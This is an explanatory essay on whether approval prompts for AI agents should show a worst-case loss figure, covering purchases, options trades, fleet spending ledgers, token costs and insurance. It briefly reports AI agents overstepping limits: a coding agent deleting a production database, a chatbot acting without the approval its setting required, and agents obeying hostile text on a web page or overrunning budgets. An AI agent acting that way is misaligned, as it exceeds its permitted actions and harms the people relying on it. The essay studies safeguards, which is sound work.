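# Showing the worst-case loss before a person approves an AI agent's action, and whether it changes the decision

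## What an approval prompt shows and what a worst-case loss is

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions on a person's behalf, such as placing an order or editing a file. Many agents ask for permission before some of these actions. The screen or message where the person allows or refuses the action is called an approval prompt. A designer could include the worst-case loss in the prompt, which is the largest amount of money the action could lose under stated assumptions. There is little direct evidence on whether people read such a figure and act on it.

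In an invented example, the owner of a small kitchenware shop lets an agent handle restocking. Insulated bottles are running low, so the agent proposes to buy 200 more at $12 each. The prompt on the owner's phone lists the item, the quantity, the $2,400 total and the card the agent will charge, with one button to approve and one to refuse. All of this is accurate, but the owner can't tell from it that the supplier is new and takes no returns. The prompt would also show the same total if the order form had a clause committing the shop to the same delivery every month.

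### Price, cap, expected loss and worst-case loss

The $2,400 is the price, the money that leaves the account once the owner approves. The owner had earlier set a ceiling of $3,000 per order in the shop's payment software. That ceiling is an enforced limit, meaning a cap on spending or loss that software outside the AI model applies whatever the person or the agent does. If the owner instead tells the agent to stay under $3,000, the limit holds only as long as the agent follows the instruction, and an agent can misread it or obey hostile text on a supplier's web page. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, which belongs to the company's earlier in-chat checkout, describes an enforced limit. Its payment token doesn't work above a maximum amount or after an expiry date.

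The expected loss is each possible loss multiplied by its probability, added up. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the bottles sell as usual, an 8 percent chance that customers dislike the colour and the whole lot goes to a clearance buyer at $8 a bottle, and a 2 percent chance that the supplier keeps the money and ships nothing. Those outcomes lose $0, $800 and $2,400, so the expected loss is

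0.90 × $0 + 0.08 × $800 + 0.02 × $2,400 = $112.

The worst-case loss is the largest of the three losses, $2,400, regardless of how likely each one is. This makes it easier to state honestly, because nobody has to guess the 2 percent. But it is also crude, because it would still be $2,400 if supplier fraud were a one-in-a-million event. A person who sees only the worst case therefore can't tell a reckless order from a routine one.

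For this order the price and the worst-case loss happen to coincide, and it would be easy to conclude that a prompt with a price on it already shows the worst case. A change in the terms is enough to pull the two apart:

| | One order, no returns | Returns for a 15% fee, refund if nothing arrives | Twelve-month commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price on the screen | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
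| Spending cap, per order | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Expected loss | $112 | $28.80 | needs a year's worth of probabilities |
| Worst-case loss | $2,400 | $360 | $28,800 |

If returns and refunds are available, the most the shop can lose is the 15 percent fee, ignoring postage. With the twelve-month clause, every monthly charge is below the $3,000 cap, so they all go through and the shop ends up owing $28,800. A tighter cap wouldn't fully solve this, because the shop would still owe the money after a payment was blocked.

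All of the worst cases in the table assume that the agent places the order once. If a dropped connection leads it to submit the order twice, both orders pass the per-order cap and the shop has $4,800 at stake. The worst cases also leave out storage costs and sales the shop misses because the bottles take up shelf space. The words "under stated assumptions" in the definition matter because a dollar figure shown without an explanation of what it covers could mislead as badly as the price does.

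Some actions have no such figure because the possible loss is unbounded, meaning it has no upper limit. The standard example is selling a call option without holding the shares. The buyer of the option can demand the shares at a fixed price, and the seller then has to buy them at the market price, which has no ceiling. An agent with access to a brokerage account could propose this trade, and the only accurate entry in the worst-case field would then be "no limit".

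### What current products put in front of the user

The bottle prompt is modelled on real ones. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay by card, on 13 November 2026, at first for Pro subscribers in the United States. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents requiring this check for every purchase as a selling point. The card network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real one. None of these steps shows the buyer how much they could lose on the purchase.

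The card behind the wallet does change the answer, because it keeps its protections for eligible disputes, according to Pogorelec's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). A buyer who gets a defective item may therefore recover the money. The protection is less clear when the item is fine but the agent chose badly. Wagman, in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), imagines a family that gives its agent a $5,000 holiday budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment was authorised and every merchant delivered, and existing dispute rules don't clearly settle who bears the loss. A spending cap is therefore a poor measure of safety. The agent stayed within the budget, yet most of the $5,000 may be gone, and the family would also have to pay for new flights if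 it still wants its holiday.

Spending limits will probably matter more as approvals for single purchases become rarer. Constantin writes that OpenAI expects users to eventually leave purchases entirely to their agents, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Wagman supports this, and says that a tool that needs approval for every purchase only speeds up checkout and isn't an agent.

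In October 2026, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduced Agent Profiles, which give each agent its own profile within a customer's account. The customer can require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy on its own up to a limit, as The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) also reported. Walmart gives $50, $100 and $200 as examples of limits but does not say whether they apply per order, per day or per month, as Rijo points out in *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (2026). If an agent orders once a day, a $100 limit allows $100 a month if it applies monthly, and about $3,000 if it applies per order or per day. Walmart compares the arrangement to adding a cardholder to a credit card, and like a card limit, the figure shows the customer how much the agent can spend.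 The controls Rijo describes don't include a figure for how much of that spending the customer could get back.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which operates beneath the approval screen, uses cryptographically signed "mandates" to record what a user asked for and approved. In a dispute, these records can show the limits the user set and the information each participant had, according to Luitel in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), but the protocol does not decide who bears the loss. Neither Luitel nor Wagman mentions a worst-case figure among the things AP2 records. If a company added one to its approval screen, a record of this kind could later prove whether the figure was displayed when the buyer approved.

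Coding agents ask for approval far more often, and about actions that have no price. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes the prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which show the text of the command it wants to run or, for a file edit, a "diff" of the old and new lines side by side. Judging such a prompt takes programming knowledge that most people lack. Money can still be at stake. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to settings that gave it write access to live systems during development work. A worst-case figure shown just before the deletion would have depended on backups and on what the business did with the data, and the agent may have known neither. A dollar figure therefore suits an order for bottles much better than a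 shell command.

### What a prompt can vary

Two surveys from 2026 describe the choices open to a designer. Wang and colleagues catalogued 59 academic papers, 21 agent systems in production and 26 security plugins, as of April. They found that 15 of the 21 production systems pause to ask the user for approval, while only 5 of the 59 papers propose a mechanism for doing so. Michael and Roesner, in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 permission systems, most of them from research papers, and then tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June. Neither survey measured what people decide when they face a prompt, so the findings can inform the design of a loss display but can't show whether it changes decisions.

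Most production prompts ask a person to approve a single command or call. Others cover a batch of related actions, a change to a file, a request for wider permissions, or a whole plan. The coding agent Devin, for example, asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. A worst-case figure has to cover everything the person is approving. If the shop owner approves "restock for the holidays" as a plan, the figure has to include the possible loss on the whole plan, not just on the bottles.

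*When the agent asks.* Some systems ask before every action. Others let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage, and ask only when it needs access outside it. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reports that this cut prompts in Claude Code by 84 percent. Other systems ask when an action matches a dangerous pattern, when the user has written a rule for it, when the agent's confidence is low, or when software rates the risk as high. RTBAS, a research prototype of that last kind, prevented all targeted attacks in its tests while losing 2 percent of its usefulness. In principle, the worst-case loss could determine when the agent asks as well as what the prompt shows. For example, the shop's agent could ask only about orders that could lose more than $500.

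An approval prompt lets the user at least allow or deny an action. The most common version in production can also remember the answer, usually through a button marked "always allow". A shop owner who sees "worst case $2,400" and presses that button has approved an unknown number of future orders, so the figure no longer covers everything the owner could lose, and only an enforced limit can prevent a much larger loss. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the user edit the action before it runs. That option seems better suited to a loss figure, because an owner who finds $2,400 too much to risk on a new supplier can cut the order to 50 bottles and still have something to sell.

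A worst-case figure in an approval prompt can influence a decision only if the prompt appears, and permission settings don't always work as labelled. The Claude chatbot gave users three options for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, it sometimes created an email draft, a fairly harmless action, without asking. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times across June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for the remote browser it controlled.

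*How much the prompt shows.* Wang and colleagues distinguish six kinds of information, and the bottle order shows how much they differ:

- a bare question, such as "Allow this action?"
- the raw command or call, which for the shop would be a line of code with a product number and a quantity
- the command with an explanation of why it might be risky, for example that the shop has never bought from this supplier
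- a diff, which could set current stock beside stock after delivery
- an abstract plan, such as "restock drinkware before the holidays"
- a short summary that the user can expand for more detail

The list does not include the amount of money at risk. The closest item is the explanation of risk, where a worst-case loss would fit naturally as a number attached to the reason. But the most detailed displays tend to appear with less common approvals, such as plans and file edits, while the everyday prompt shows a single line of raw command. Researchers have also given little attention to financial loss. Michael and Roesner mention attacks that spend a person's money on unintended tasks, but only among the threats that future permission systems should consider.

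### Two rates to watch

Deciding whether to show the worst-case loss on the owner's phone requires measuring two rates. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden requests that people approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless, wanted requests that they approve. Both are needed because a sufficiently alarming screen can lower the unsafe approval rate by scaring people into rejecting every request.

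Suppose the agent sends the shop owner 100 requests over a season, 20 of them harmful. With the ordinary prompt, the owner approves 12 of the 20 harmful requests and 76 of the 80 legitimate ones, so the unsafe approval rate is 60 percent and the legitimate approval rate is 95 percent. If adding a worst-case figure led the owner to approve 6 harmful requests and 75 legitimate ones, it would be a clear improvement. If the owner instead approved 6 and 40, the shop would lose half of the orders it needs, and the owner would probably soon switch the prompts off. The question is whether adding the figure lowers the unsafe approval rate without also lowering the legitimate one.

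## How the largest possible loss is calculated

Software calculates the worst-case loss the same way for every action: it lists the ways the action could end, adds up what the person pays or owes in each, subtracts the money that is certain to come back, and keeps the largest result. The list is short for buying a box of bottles. It is endless for selling a call option without owning the shares, because the share price has no upper limit. For deleting a database, nobody may know what to include.

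### Purchases and subscriptions

For a purchase at a fixed price,

worst-case loss = price + fees − guaranteed refund.

The bottle order costs $2,400 and has a 15 percent return fee, so the guaranteed refund is $2,040. The largest possible loss is $360, plus return postage if the shop has to pay it. A refund that the supplier may refuse counts as zero, as does a card dispute that the shop might lose.

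The formula leaves out any harm the goods do after they arrive. If the lids leak and ruin some customers' laptops, the shop might owe those customers far more than $2,400, while the supplier's terms cap the supplier's liability at the price of the order. Nobody can set an upper limit on the customers' claims in advance, so a sensible prompt would leave them out and say so, for example with "not counting claims from customers". Even the easiest case therefore has a finite answer only because someone chose to exclude some losses.

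A subscription adds time to the formula:

worst-case loss = price per period × number of periods the customer can't get out of + cancellation fee.

If an agent signs a shop up for stock-tracking software at $80 a month with a twelve-month minimum, the shop is committed to paying $960. If the contract renews for another year unless the customer cancels 30 days ahead, missing the first deadline raises the total to $1,920, and each later miss adds another $960. The approval prompt therefore needs a cut-off date and an assumption about whether anyone will remember to cancel. If the provider can also raise the price at will, or charges by use, the prompt can't give a reliable maximum unless the contract caps the bill.

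### Token swaps and shares

A token swap exchanges one cryptocurrency for another, often through a program that carries out the trade automatically. The trader can set a minimum amount to receive. If the program can't deliver that much, the trade fails and the trader keeps the original tokens, minus a network fee. This gives

worst-case loss = value given up − (minimum received × market price) + network fee.

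A trader who pays $1,000 for 500 tokens worth $2 each, and accepts no fewer than 495, can lose at most $10 on the exchange. A $3 fee raises the largest possible loss to $13.

The market price in that formula must come from a source outside the swap. If few people trade the token, the program might quote only 100 tokens for the same $1,000. Software that sets the minimum 1 percent below the quote would then accept 99 tokens, worth $198. The trader would lose $805 even though the swap stayed within its 1 percent tolerance.

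The $13 also covers only losses from the trade itself. If the tokens were worthless a month later, the trader would have lost $1,003. Either figure could be right for a prompt, depending on whether the person wants to check the trade or the investment.

With shares the second kind of loss is the one that matters. A share can fall to zero but no further, and shareholders don't owe the company's debts, so

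worst-case loss = number of shares × purchase price + commission.

The most a customer can lose by buying 100 shares at $50 with their own money is $5,000 plus commission. The order needs a limit price, because the cost of an order at the market price isn't fixed until it goes through. A customer who borrows to buy shares can lose more than they put in. Wang and Saxena (2026) note in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* that US rules limit initial borrowing so that $5,000 of a customer's own money can buy at most $10,000 of shares. If those shares go to zero, the customer loses the $5,000 and owes another $5,000 plus interest.

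A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and has to buy them back later at whatever they cost by then. Because the share price has no upper limit, the worst-case loss is unlimited, yet the prompt for a short sale of 100 shares at $50 might show $5,000 coming in.

### An options trade worked through

A worst-case figure adds the most for options, because the screen can show money coming in on a trade that could lose money. A call option gives its holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price, called the strike, until an expiry date. A put option gives the right to sell shares at the strike. A standard US contract covers 100 shares. The buyer pays the seller a premium and can let the option lapse, so never loses more than the premium. The seller keeps the premium but has to trade if the holder uses the option, which is called assignment.

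| Position | Worst-case loss per contract |
| --- | --- |
| Buy a call or a put | premium × 100 |
| Sell a put | (strike − premium) × 100 |
| Sell a put and buy one with a lower strike | (gap between strikes − net premium) × 100 |
| Sell a call while holding the shares | (price paid for the shares − premium) × 100 |
| Sell a call without holding the shares | no limit |

All premiums in the table are per share, and the formulas leave out commissions.

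Wang and Saxena use a trade called a bull put spread, a bet that a share will stay above a certain price. The trader sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys one with a strike of $95 and the same expiry date. Each put is a "leg" of the trade. The trader receives more for the first put than they pay for the second. The difference is called the credit, and here it is $1 a share, or $100 a contract.

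If the share ends at $80, the holder of the 100 put makes the trader pay $100 for shares worth $80, a loss of $20 a share. The trader's own put lets them sell those shares at $95, which recovers $15. After the $1 credit the loss is $4 a share, or $400 a contract. Every dollar the share falls below $95 costs the trader a dollar on one leg and earns it back on the other, so the loss stops there:

(5 − 1) × 100 = $400.

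Without the 95 put, nothing stops it until the share reaches zero:

(100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900.

| Share price at expiry | Both legs | Only the sold put |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $105 | +$100 | +$100 |
| $99 | $0 | $0 |
| $97 | −$200 | −$200 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $80 | −$400 | −$1,900 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

The comparison uses a $1 credit in both cases so that the missing leg is the only difference. In practice, a trader who skips the 95 put also saves its price. If that price is $1.50, the credit rises to $2.50 and the worst-case loss is $9,750, still about 24 times the maximum loss on the full spread.

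The two trades are identical as long as the share stays at $95 or above. A customer could approve the single put and collect the premium month after month without seeing any difference from the safer version. The approval prompt wouldn't help much either, since it would show a credit of $100 or more, whereas the price of the bottles at least gave the owner the right order of magnitude of the possible loss.

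A call option sold for a $1 premium with a strike price of $100 has no maximum loss. If the share price rises to $150, the seller loses $4,900 per contract, and at $500 the loss is $39,900. Buying a second call with a strike price of $105 would cap the loss at $400, assuming a net credit of $1 per share for the two trades. Wang and Saxena mention a fund that sold uncovered natural-gas options. After prices jumped 18 percent in 2018, its roughly 290 clients learned that they had lost everything in their accounts and might also owe the broker money.

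The $400 maximum holds only if both legs go through and the trader keeps both until expiry. If the broker fills the sold put first, or the agent later closes only the 95 put, the trader is exposed to the larger loss. Wang and Saxena therefore want brokers to calculate the worst case for the whole order and for each leg. Early assignment creates a different problem, because the holder of the 100 put can exercise it before expiry and the trader then has to find $10,000 to buy 100 shares. The 95 put still protects most of that money, so "you could lose $400" remains true, but a customer with $1,000 in the account would not expect to need $10,000.

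### How many trading agents calculate a maximum loss

This arithmetic is simple, and brokers already do much of it when they decide how much cash a customer must hold against a position. Wang and Saxena audited options-trading agents, partly to find out how many do this arithmetic before placing an order. They found 765 projects through six searches on GitHub, a site where developers publish code. They narrowed these to 468 with a keyword filter, then read those and kept 215. Each of the 215 either uses a language model to make, propose or vet options decisions, or gives one access to options trading.

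The researchers scored 26 systems in depth. They included every broker interface for agents that they found (8), every eligible academic system (2) and every eligible open-source project with at least 20 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity (7). They chose the other 9 from less popular projects to cover a range of designs. For each system, they graded 18 safeguards as enforced by software outside the model, optional or dependent on the agent's cooperation, or not mentioned in any public document. They then derived the worst reachable loss from how freely the agent can trade and which kinds of order it can place in the most permissive documented setup.

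Of the 26 systems, 22 can place orders, but only 4 of those compute a maximum loss and enforce it before entering a trade. Thirteen of the 26 can reach unbounded loss, and the scores for individual systems show that none of these 13 computes and enforces a maximum. Two of the four that do are the interfaces of the brokers Alpaca and Robinhood, neither of which offers uncovered options to agents. The other two are open-source projects, one with three stars and the other with none.

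Seventeen systems in this group can trade with no mandatory human step, and only three require a person to approve every order in every documented setup: the AI integration at Interactive Brokers, a connector from the broker TradeStation, and a small open-source terminal for the crypto exchange Deribit. All three still allow orders with unbounded loss. At Interactive Brokers, for instance, the AI drafts an order and the customer reviews and submits it, but a customer with the highest options permission can submit an uncovered call. The public documents for the two broker products mention no maximum-loss calculation. The maximum-loss figure would matter most in these products because a person already looks at every order. Wang and Saxena recommend putting it on the confirmation screen.

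Ten of the 22 systems that place orders have a firm check before a trade, such as a cap on order size or mandatory human approval. Neither limits the loss on an uncovered call, because the possible loss on even one contract is unlimited.

The counts are based on documents, so they don't show what each customer's account permits. A customer whose broker hasn't approved them for uncovered options can't incur an unbounded loss, even if the agent's code allows it. One coder and a language model did the scoring, with no second coder to check agreement. Nine of the 26 projects were hand-picked, so the overall share of 13 in 26 is a poor estimate for the market. Without those nine, the share is 11 in 17. Wang and Saxena found no public report of an actual loss by an autonomous options agent. They also tested no customers, so the audit shows how rarely the worst-case figure exists, but not what people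 would do with it.

### Why single figures don't bound the total

Even when every approval prompt shows a correct worst case, a person can still be badly exposed, because each figure covers one action and the person is responsible for all of them. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a hypothetical business with fifty purchasing agents, one for each product line. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and the business tolerates $250,000 of total exposure in a trading day. On most days the agents buy at different times and stay within that tolerance. Then a supplier announces a price rise, which gives every agent a reason to buy immediately. If each places one $50,000 order, the business has committed $2.5 million, even though every agent stayed within its own limit.

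Adding up the worst cases would catch this. The largest total loss can never exceed the sum of the largest individual losses, so a business that added them up and stopped at $250,000 would be safe. It would also have to stop after five full-size orders, even though it could cancel some of them or get refunds. The shared ledger in Mohammadi's design charges less than the full price:

1. An agent proposes an order. Software outside the model works out what kind of action it is from the tool and the request, and doesn't rely on the agent's description.
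2. A pricing service estimates the loss that would remain after cancellations and refunds, and sets the charge high enough to cover 95 percent of outcomes. In Mohammadi's simulation the charge is 52 percent of the order's value.
3. The ledger checks the charge against the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the whole business. If it fits all three, the ledger reserves the amount in each. If it doesn't fit one of them, the ledger refuses the order.
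4. When the order goes through, the reservation becomes a committed charge. If the agent cancels, the ledger releases the money.

A $50,000 order therefore uses $26,000 of the budget, and nine use $234,000. A tenth would bring the total to $260,000, so the ledger rejects it, even though it is the same size as the others and within its agent's own limit.

In 300 simulated runs with separate limits only, the fifty agents exceeded the tolerance every time, losing an average of 2.4 times the permitted $250,000, or about $600,000. With a thousand agents, average losses were 48 times the tolerance. The ledger kept losses near half the tolerance at every fleet size. Splitting a purchase into many small orders doesn't evade the ledger, because it counts the money at risk, not the number of orders. Halting the agents once losses reached the limit worked less well. When losses were reported late, they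 had already reached 2.2 times the tolerance before the agents stopped.

The drawback of this safety is that the ledger refuses orders. During the rush to buy, it let through only 14 percent of the extra purchases, and afterwards it blocked ordinary purchases until the budget reset. A manager could approve exceptions, which the design records separately.

The ledger's charge covers only 95 percent of outcomes, so it isn't a worst-case loss. Adding up the charges for separate orders can also understate the charge for all of them together. Suppose two orders each have an independent 4 percent chance that the supplier disappears with $1,000. The charge for either order alone is zero, but the chance that at least one supplier disappears is 7.8 percent, so the charge for both orders together is $1,000.

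A shared cause makes this worse, because the shortage that prompts every agent to buy may also leave suppliers unable to pay refunds. When Mohammadi cut the average recovery from 75 to 25 percent during the rush, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59 percent of runs while the ledger still showed the business within budget. A running total on an approval prompt would have the same weakness if it added up likely losses instead of worst-case losses. The study is a simulation, so it provides no evidence of how a manager would respond to such a total.

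### Deleted data, signed contracts and the agent's own bill

Some losses have no set price. For deleted data, the natural estimate is the cost of rebuilding it plus the business lost in the meantime. If the shop has a working backup from last night, it loses a day of records and some hours of work, but without one it may be unable to rebuild its customer list however much it spends. Mohammadi lets the ledger keep separate accounts for money, data loss, downtime and legal exposure where no common unit makes sense, and applies the highest rate that might apply to any action the software can't identify. That is cautious, but a prompt built on it would show alarming figures for many harmless actions.

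The largest possible loss from a signed contract is easier to calculate when the contract only commits the signer to payments. A three-year lease on a storage unit at $500 a month can cost $18,000. If the tenant can leave after a year by paying two extra months, the worst case falls to $7,000, assuming the tenant remembers to leave. But a clause that makes the tenant cover the landlord's losses from a fire, with no cap, makes the possible loss unlimited. Finding that clause requires reading the contract, and an agent that misses it will give a precise figure that is far too low.

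The agent's own running cost is billed in dollars but is hard to predict. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, so the bill depends on how many steps it takes, which nobody knows at the start. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 500 real software problems and ran each problem four times. On average, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest for the same model and problem. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another.

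Bai and colleagues let each model inspect the code and then estimate how many tokens it would need. The estimates were poor. Their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the estimates rose exactly in step with actual use. All eight models tended to underestimate, whereas a worst-case figure should err on the high side. Two of them also used more than twice as many tokens on the estimate as on the task.

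Models also often miss the true figure when asked for a range instead of one number. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate at each step how much more a task would consume. In the task closest to the shop's situation, the model manages a warehouse for 24 weeks and commits dollars, time and storage space as it orders stock. The true figure fell inside the models' ranges between 17 and 50 percent of the time, depending on the model. Across all the tasks, every model underestimated more often than it overestimated. A small model that the researchers trained specifically on warehouse costs gave ranges that contained the true figure 78.5 percent of the time, so models can learn to do this better, but training on one task carried over poorly to others.

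A separate forecasting program may be a better source for the number than the agent. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) built one from records of past runs and compared it with the agents' own estimates. Before the task started, the forecaster's ranges contained 82.0 percent of outcomes and the agents' contained 52.7 percent, though both were meant to contain 90 percent. For single-number estimates across six models, the forecaster did slightly worse on average than the best rival method at the start, which is when an approval prompt appears. Its advantage appeared mostly once the work was under way. Newer models may predict their costs better, but even a perfectly calibrated 90 percent range misses one outcome in ten.

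Setting a maximum for running costs makes more sense than predicting one. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, drawn from public reports on 21 open-source projects. Endless retries were the most common mechanism in the wider catalogue, and some of the software had no spending cap to switch on. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. Khan searched for failures, so the catalogue can't show how common they are.

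Khan's remedy reserves a high estimate of the cost before each call to the model and refuses the call if the total would pass the cap. Spending stayed under the cap in all 382 live test sessions. The default version reserved four to six times what the calls cost, so an agent could be refused further calls with most of its budget unspent. The guarantee doesn't extend to models whose providers bill for hidden reasoning that the normal output limit doesn't cover. Where the guarantee holds, the approval prompt can show the cap as the worst-case running cost without a forecast.

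### What escrow and insurance change

Protection such as escrow, in which a third party holds a payment until the seller delivers, can lower the user's worst-case loss without making the agent more reliable. In the bottle order, escrow rules out the $2,400 loss to a supplier that ships nothing. The worst remaining outcome on the owner's list is the clearance sale, which loses $800 plus the escrow fee.

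Escrow doesn't help when the agent needs the money to do the job, as in currency trading. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of payment rules that adds insurance for such tasks. An underwriter, the party that takes on the risk, charges the user a premium and may require the agent's provider to put up collateral. If the agent fails in a way the policy covers, the underwriter repays the loss up to a fixed limit. The user's position becomes

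worst-case loss = premium + any fee not refunded + the part of the loss above the payout limit.

In Hua and colleagues' example, a user named Andy has an agent exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The provider's $2 fee goes into escrow, and the premium is $0.20. Hua and colleagues don't give a payout limit, so the last two rows of the table below use assumed limits. The table also assumes that Andy gets the fee back after a failure but not the premium.

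| Arrangement | Andy's loss if the whole $10 disappears |
| --- | --- |
| Andy pays the fee in advance, no insurance | $12.00 |
| Fee in escrow, no insurance | $10.00 |
| Fee in escrow, insurance up to $10 | $0.20 |
| Fee in escrow, insurance up to $6 | $4.20 |

These figures hold only for failures the policy covers. If the agent makes the exchange correctly and the Canadian dollar then falls, Andy probably bears that loss. A fixed payout also can't make an unlimited loss finite, so the underwriter would have to accept unlimited liability. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, retells the example with $10,000 and an agent that makes an unauthorised bet with borrowed money. If the account lets the agent borrow enough, a $10,000 policy might cover only part of the damage.

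Hua and colleagues tested the standard in a simulation and left others to price the risk. According to Lichtenberg, the researchers expect accurate pricing to be the main obstacle. An underwriter who can't estimate how often an agent fails will either charge too much or refuse cover.

The standard also changes who approves. Once Andy has paid the premium, the underwriter can authorise the release of his money on his behalf, so an insured user may see no further prompt. If he declines the premium, or the provider refuses to put up collateral, the job goes ahead only if he signs an override accepting the full risk. Hua and colleagues require the override message to include the job number, a reference to the agreement, the decision and a signature, but do not require it to state the amount he could lose.

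## What theory predicts a loss figure will do to an approval

Suppose an approval prompt does state the most a person could lose. In the simplest model, the person weighs that amount against what they stand to gain. If an action gains B when it works, loses L when it fails, and fails with probability p, approving it makes money on average when

(1 − p) × B > p × L.

If refusing gains and loses nothing, approving breaks even when the probability of failure is p = B / (B + L), where B is the benefit if the action succeeds and L is the loss if it fails. The person should approve only if they think failure is less likely than that.

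### The break-even rule

Say the shop's agent finds a deal that would save the owner $40. If the owner could lose $200 on it, the break-even probability of a loss is 40 / 240, or 16.7 percent. If the owner could lose $2,000, it is 40 / 2,040, or 2.0 percent. An agent that gets 5 percent of deals wrong is therefore reliable enough when the possible loss is $200, but not when it is $2,000.

The rule also predicts whose decision a loss figure should change. Suppose the prompt shows a price of $200, but a ten-month commitment makes the worst-case loss $2,000. An owner who assumes $200 is the most they can lose and puts the chance of failure at 5 percent would approve, then refuse on seeing the real figure. At 1 percent, the owner would approve either way, and at 20 percent they would refuse either way. Under the rule, even a perfectly careful reader changes their decision only if their estimate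 falls between 2.0 and 16.7 percent. An experiment in which a loss figure changed few decisions therefore wouldn't prove that people had ignored it.

### What the worst case leaves out

The rule needs a probability, and the worst-case loss doesn't provide one. Here are two deals that would look the same on a prompt showing only the gain and the worst case:

| | Regular supplier | Unknown website |
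| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain if the deal works | $40 | $40 |
| Worst-case loss | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Chance of failure | 0.1% | 10% |
| Average result | +$37.96 | −$164 |

The owner has to estimate how likely the loss is, and may have little evidence for doing so. The agent could offer an estimate, but agents are poor at forecasting even their own running costs.

The calculation also treats every failure as a total loss. If half the failures ended in a full refund, the average failure would cost $1,000 and the break-even probability would rise to 3.8 percent. Using the worst case as L makes the rule too strict when the average failure costs less than the maximum.

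Sometimes the worst case is enough to decide without a probability. If the most the owner could lose is $2, the break-even probability is 95 percent, and almost any agent is reliable enough. At the other extreme, the loss could ruin the owner. Money normally matters less to people the more they have, which implies risk aversion, as *rediscovering risk* explains. One standard model gives equal value to equal percentage changes in wealth. Under that assumption, an owner with $100,000 should accept the $2,000 risk if the chance of failure is below 1.9 percent, almost the same limit as before. The limit falls to 1.0 percent for an owner with $2,500 and 0.4 percent for one with $2,010, and it reaches zero when the owner could lose everything.

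An unbounded loss also pushes the break-even probability to zero. "No limit" is therefore a good reason for a shop owner to refuse, though a large trading firm might reasonably accept the same trade if it can offset the risk elsewhere.

In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) allows that when nobody can estimate the probability of a loss, people might do well to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. But refusing a purchase usually loses no money directly, so an owner who followed this rule literally would refuse every deal that could lose a dollar. Most decisions about an agent's purchases involve possible losses that are neither trivial nor ruinous, and for those the owner needs at least a rough idea of the odds.

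### Reasons to expect more refusals

People tend to weigh losses more than equal gains, a pattern called loss aversion, whereas the break-even rule weighs them equally. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had 25 graduate students make a long series of choices about gambles. The typical student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome paid about $202. Tversky and Kahneman fitted their full model to the choices and estimated that a loss counted 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. If the shop owner weighs the $2,000 loss that heavily, the break-even probability for the $40 saving falls from 2.0 to 0.9 percent.

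In the same theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and the wording of a choice can move that point. An owner might think of $2,000 as the price of some mugs until the prompt labels it a loss. People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight. By the experiment's median estimates, they give a 5 percent chance of a loss about the weight that an 11 percent chance should get. Both effects would make the owner more cautious, including about some good deals.

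People may also give too little weight to how likely a loss is. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people what they would pay to avoid some chance of a short, painful electric shock. Sunstein reports that the median answer was $7 for a 1 percent chance and only $10 for a 99 percent chance. He calls this probability neglect and argues that it is especially large when people focus on the worst case. A prompt that shows the worst case without its probability seems likely to encourage this neglect.

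In an experiment by Sunstein, 83 law students said what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. For some students, the stated risk was ten times as high as for others. Average payments were 2.7 times as high for the larger risk when the question described the cancer plainly, and 1.8 times as high when it described the cancer as gruesome and painful. The difference between these ratios could be chance, but both are far below ten.

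In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, an article for The New Republic, Sunstein concludes that people who focus on the worst case will probably try to avoid it. On this view, the loss figure would reduce approvals for the regular supplier nearly as much as for the unknown website.

### Reasons to expect little change

In the second half of the shock experiment, the bad outcome was a $20 penalty, and people by contrast took the probability into account fairly well. The median payment to avoid the penalty was $1 for a 1 percent chance and $18 for a 99 percent chance, against expected losses of $0.20 and $19.80. Rottenstreich and Hsee suggest that neglect of probability comes from strong feelings about an outcome and may not apply to differences in money. *Valuing Money and Things* offers a more mechanical explanation, that people can roughly combine a dollar amount with a probability but can't easily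 do this with an outcome that isn't a number.

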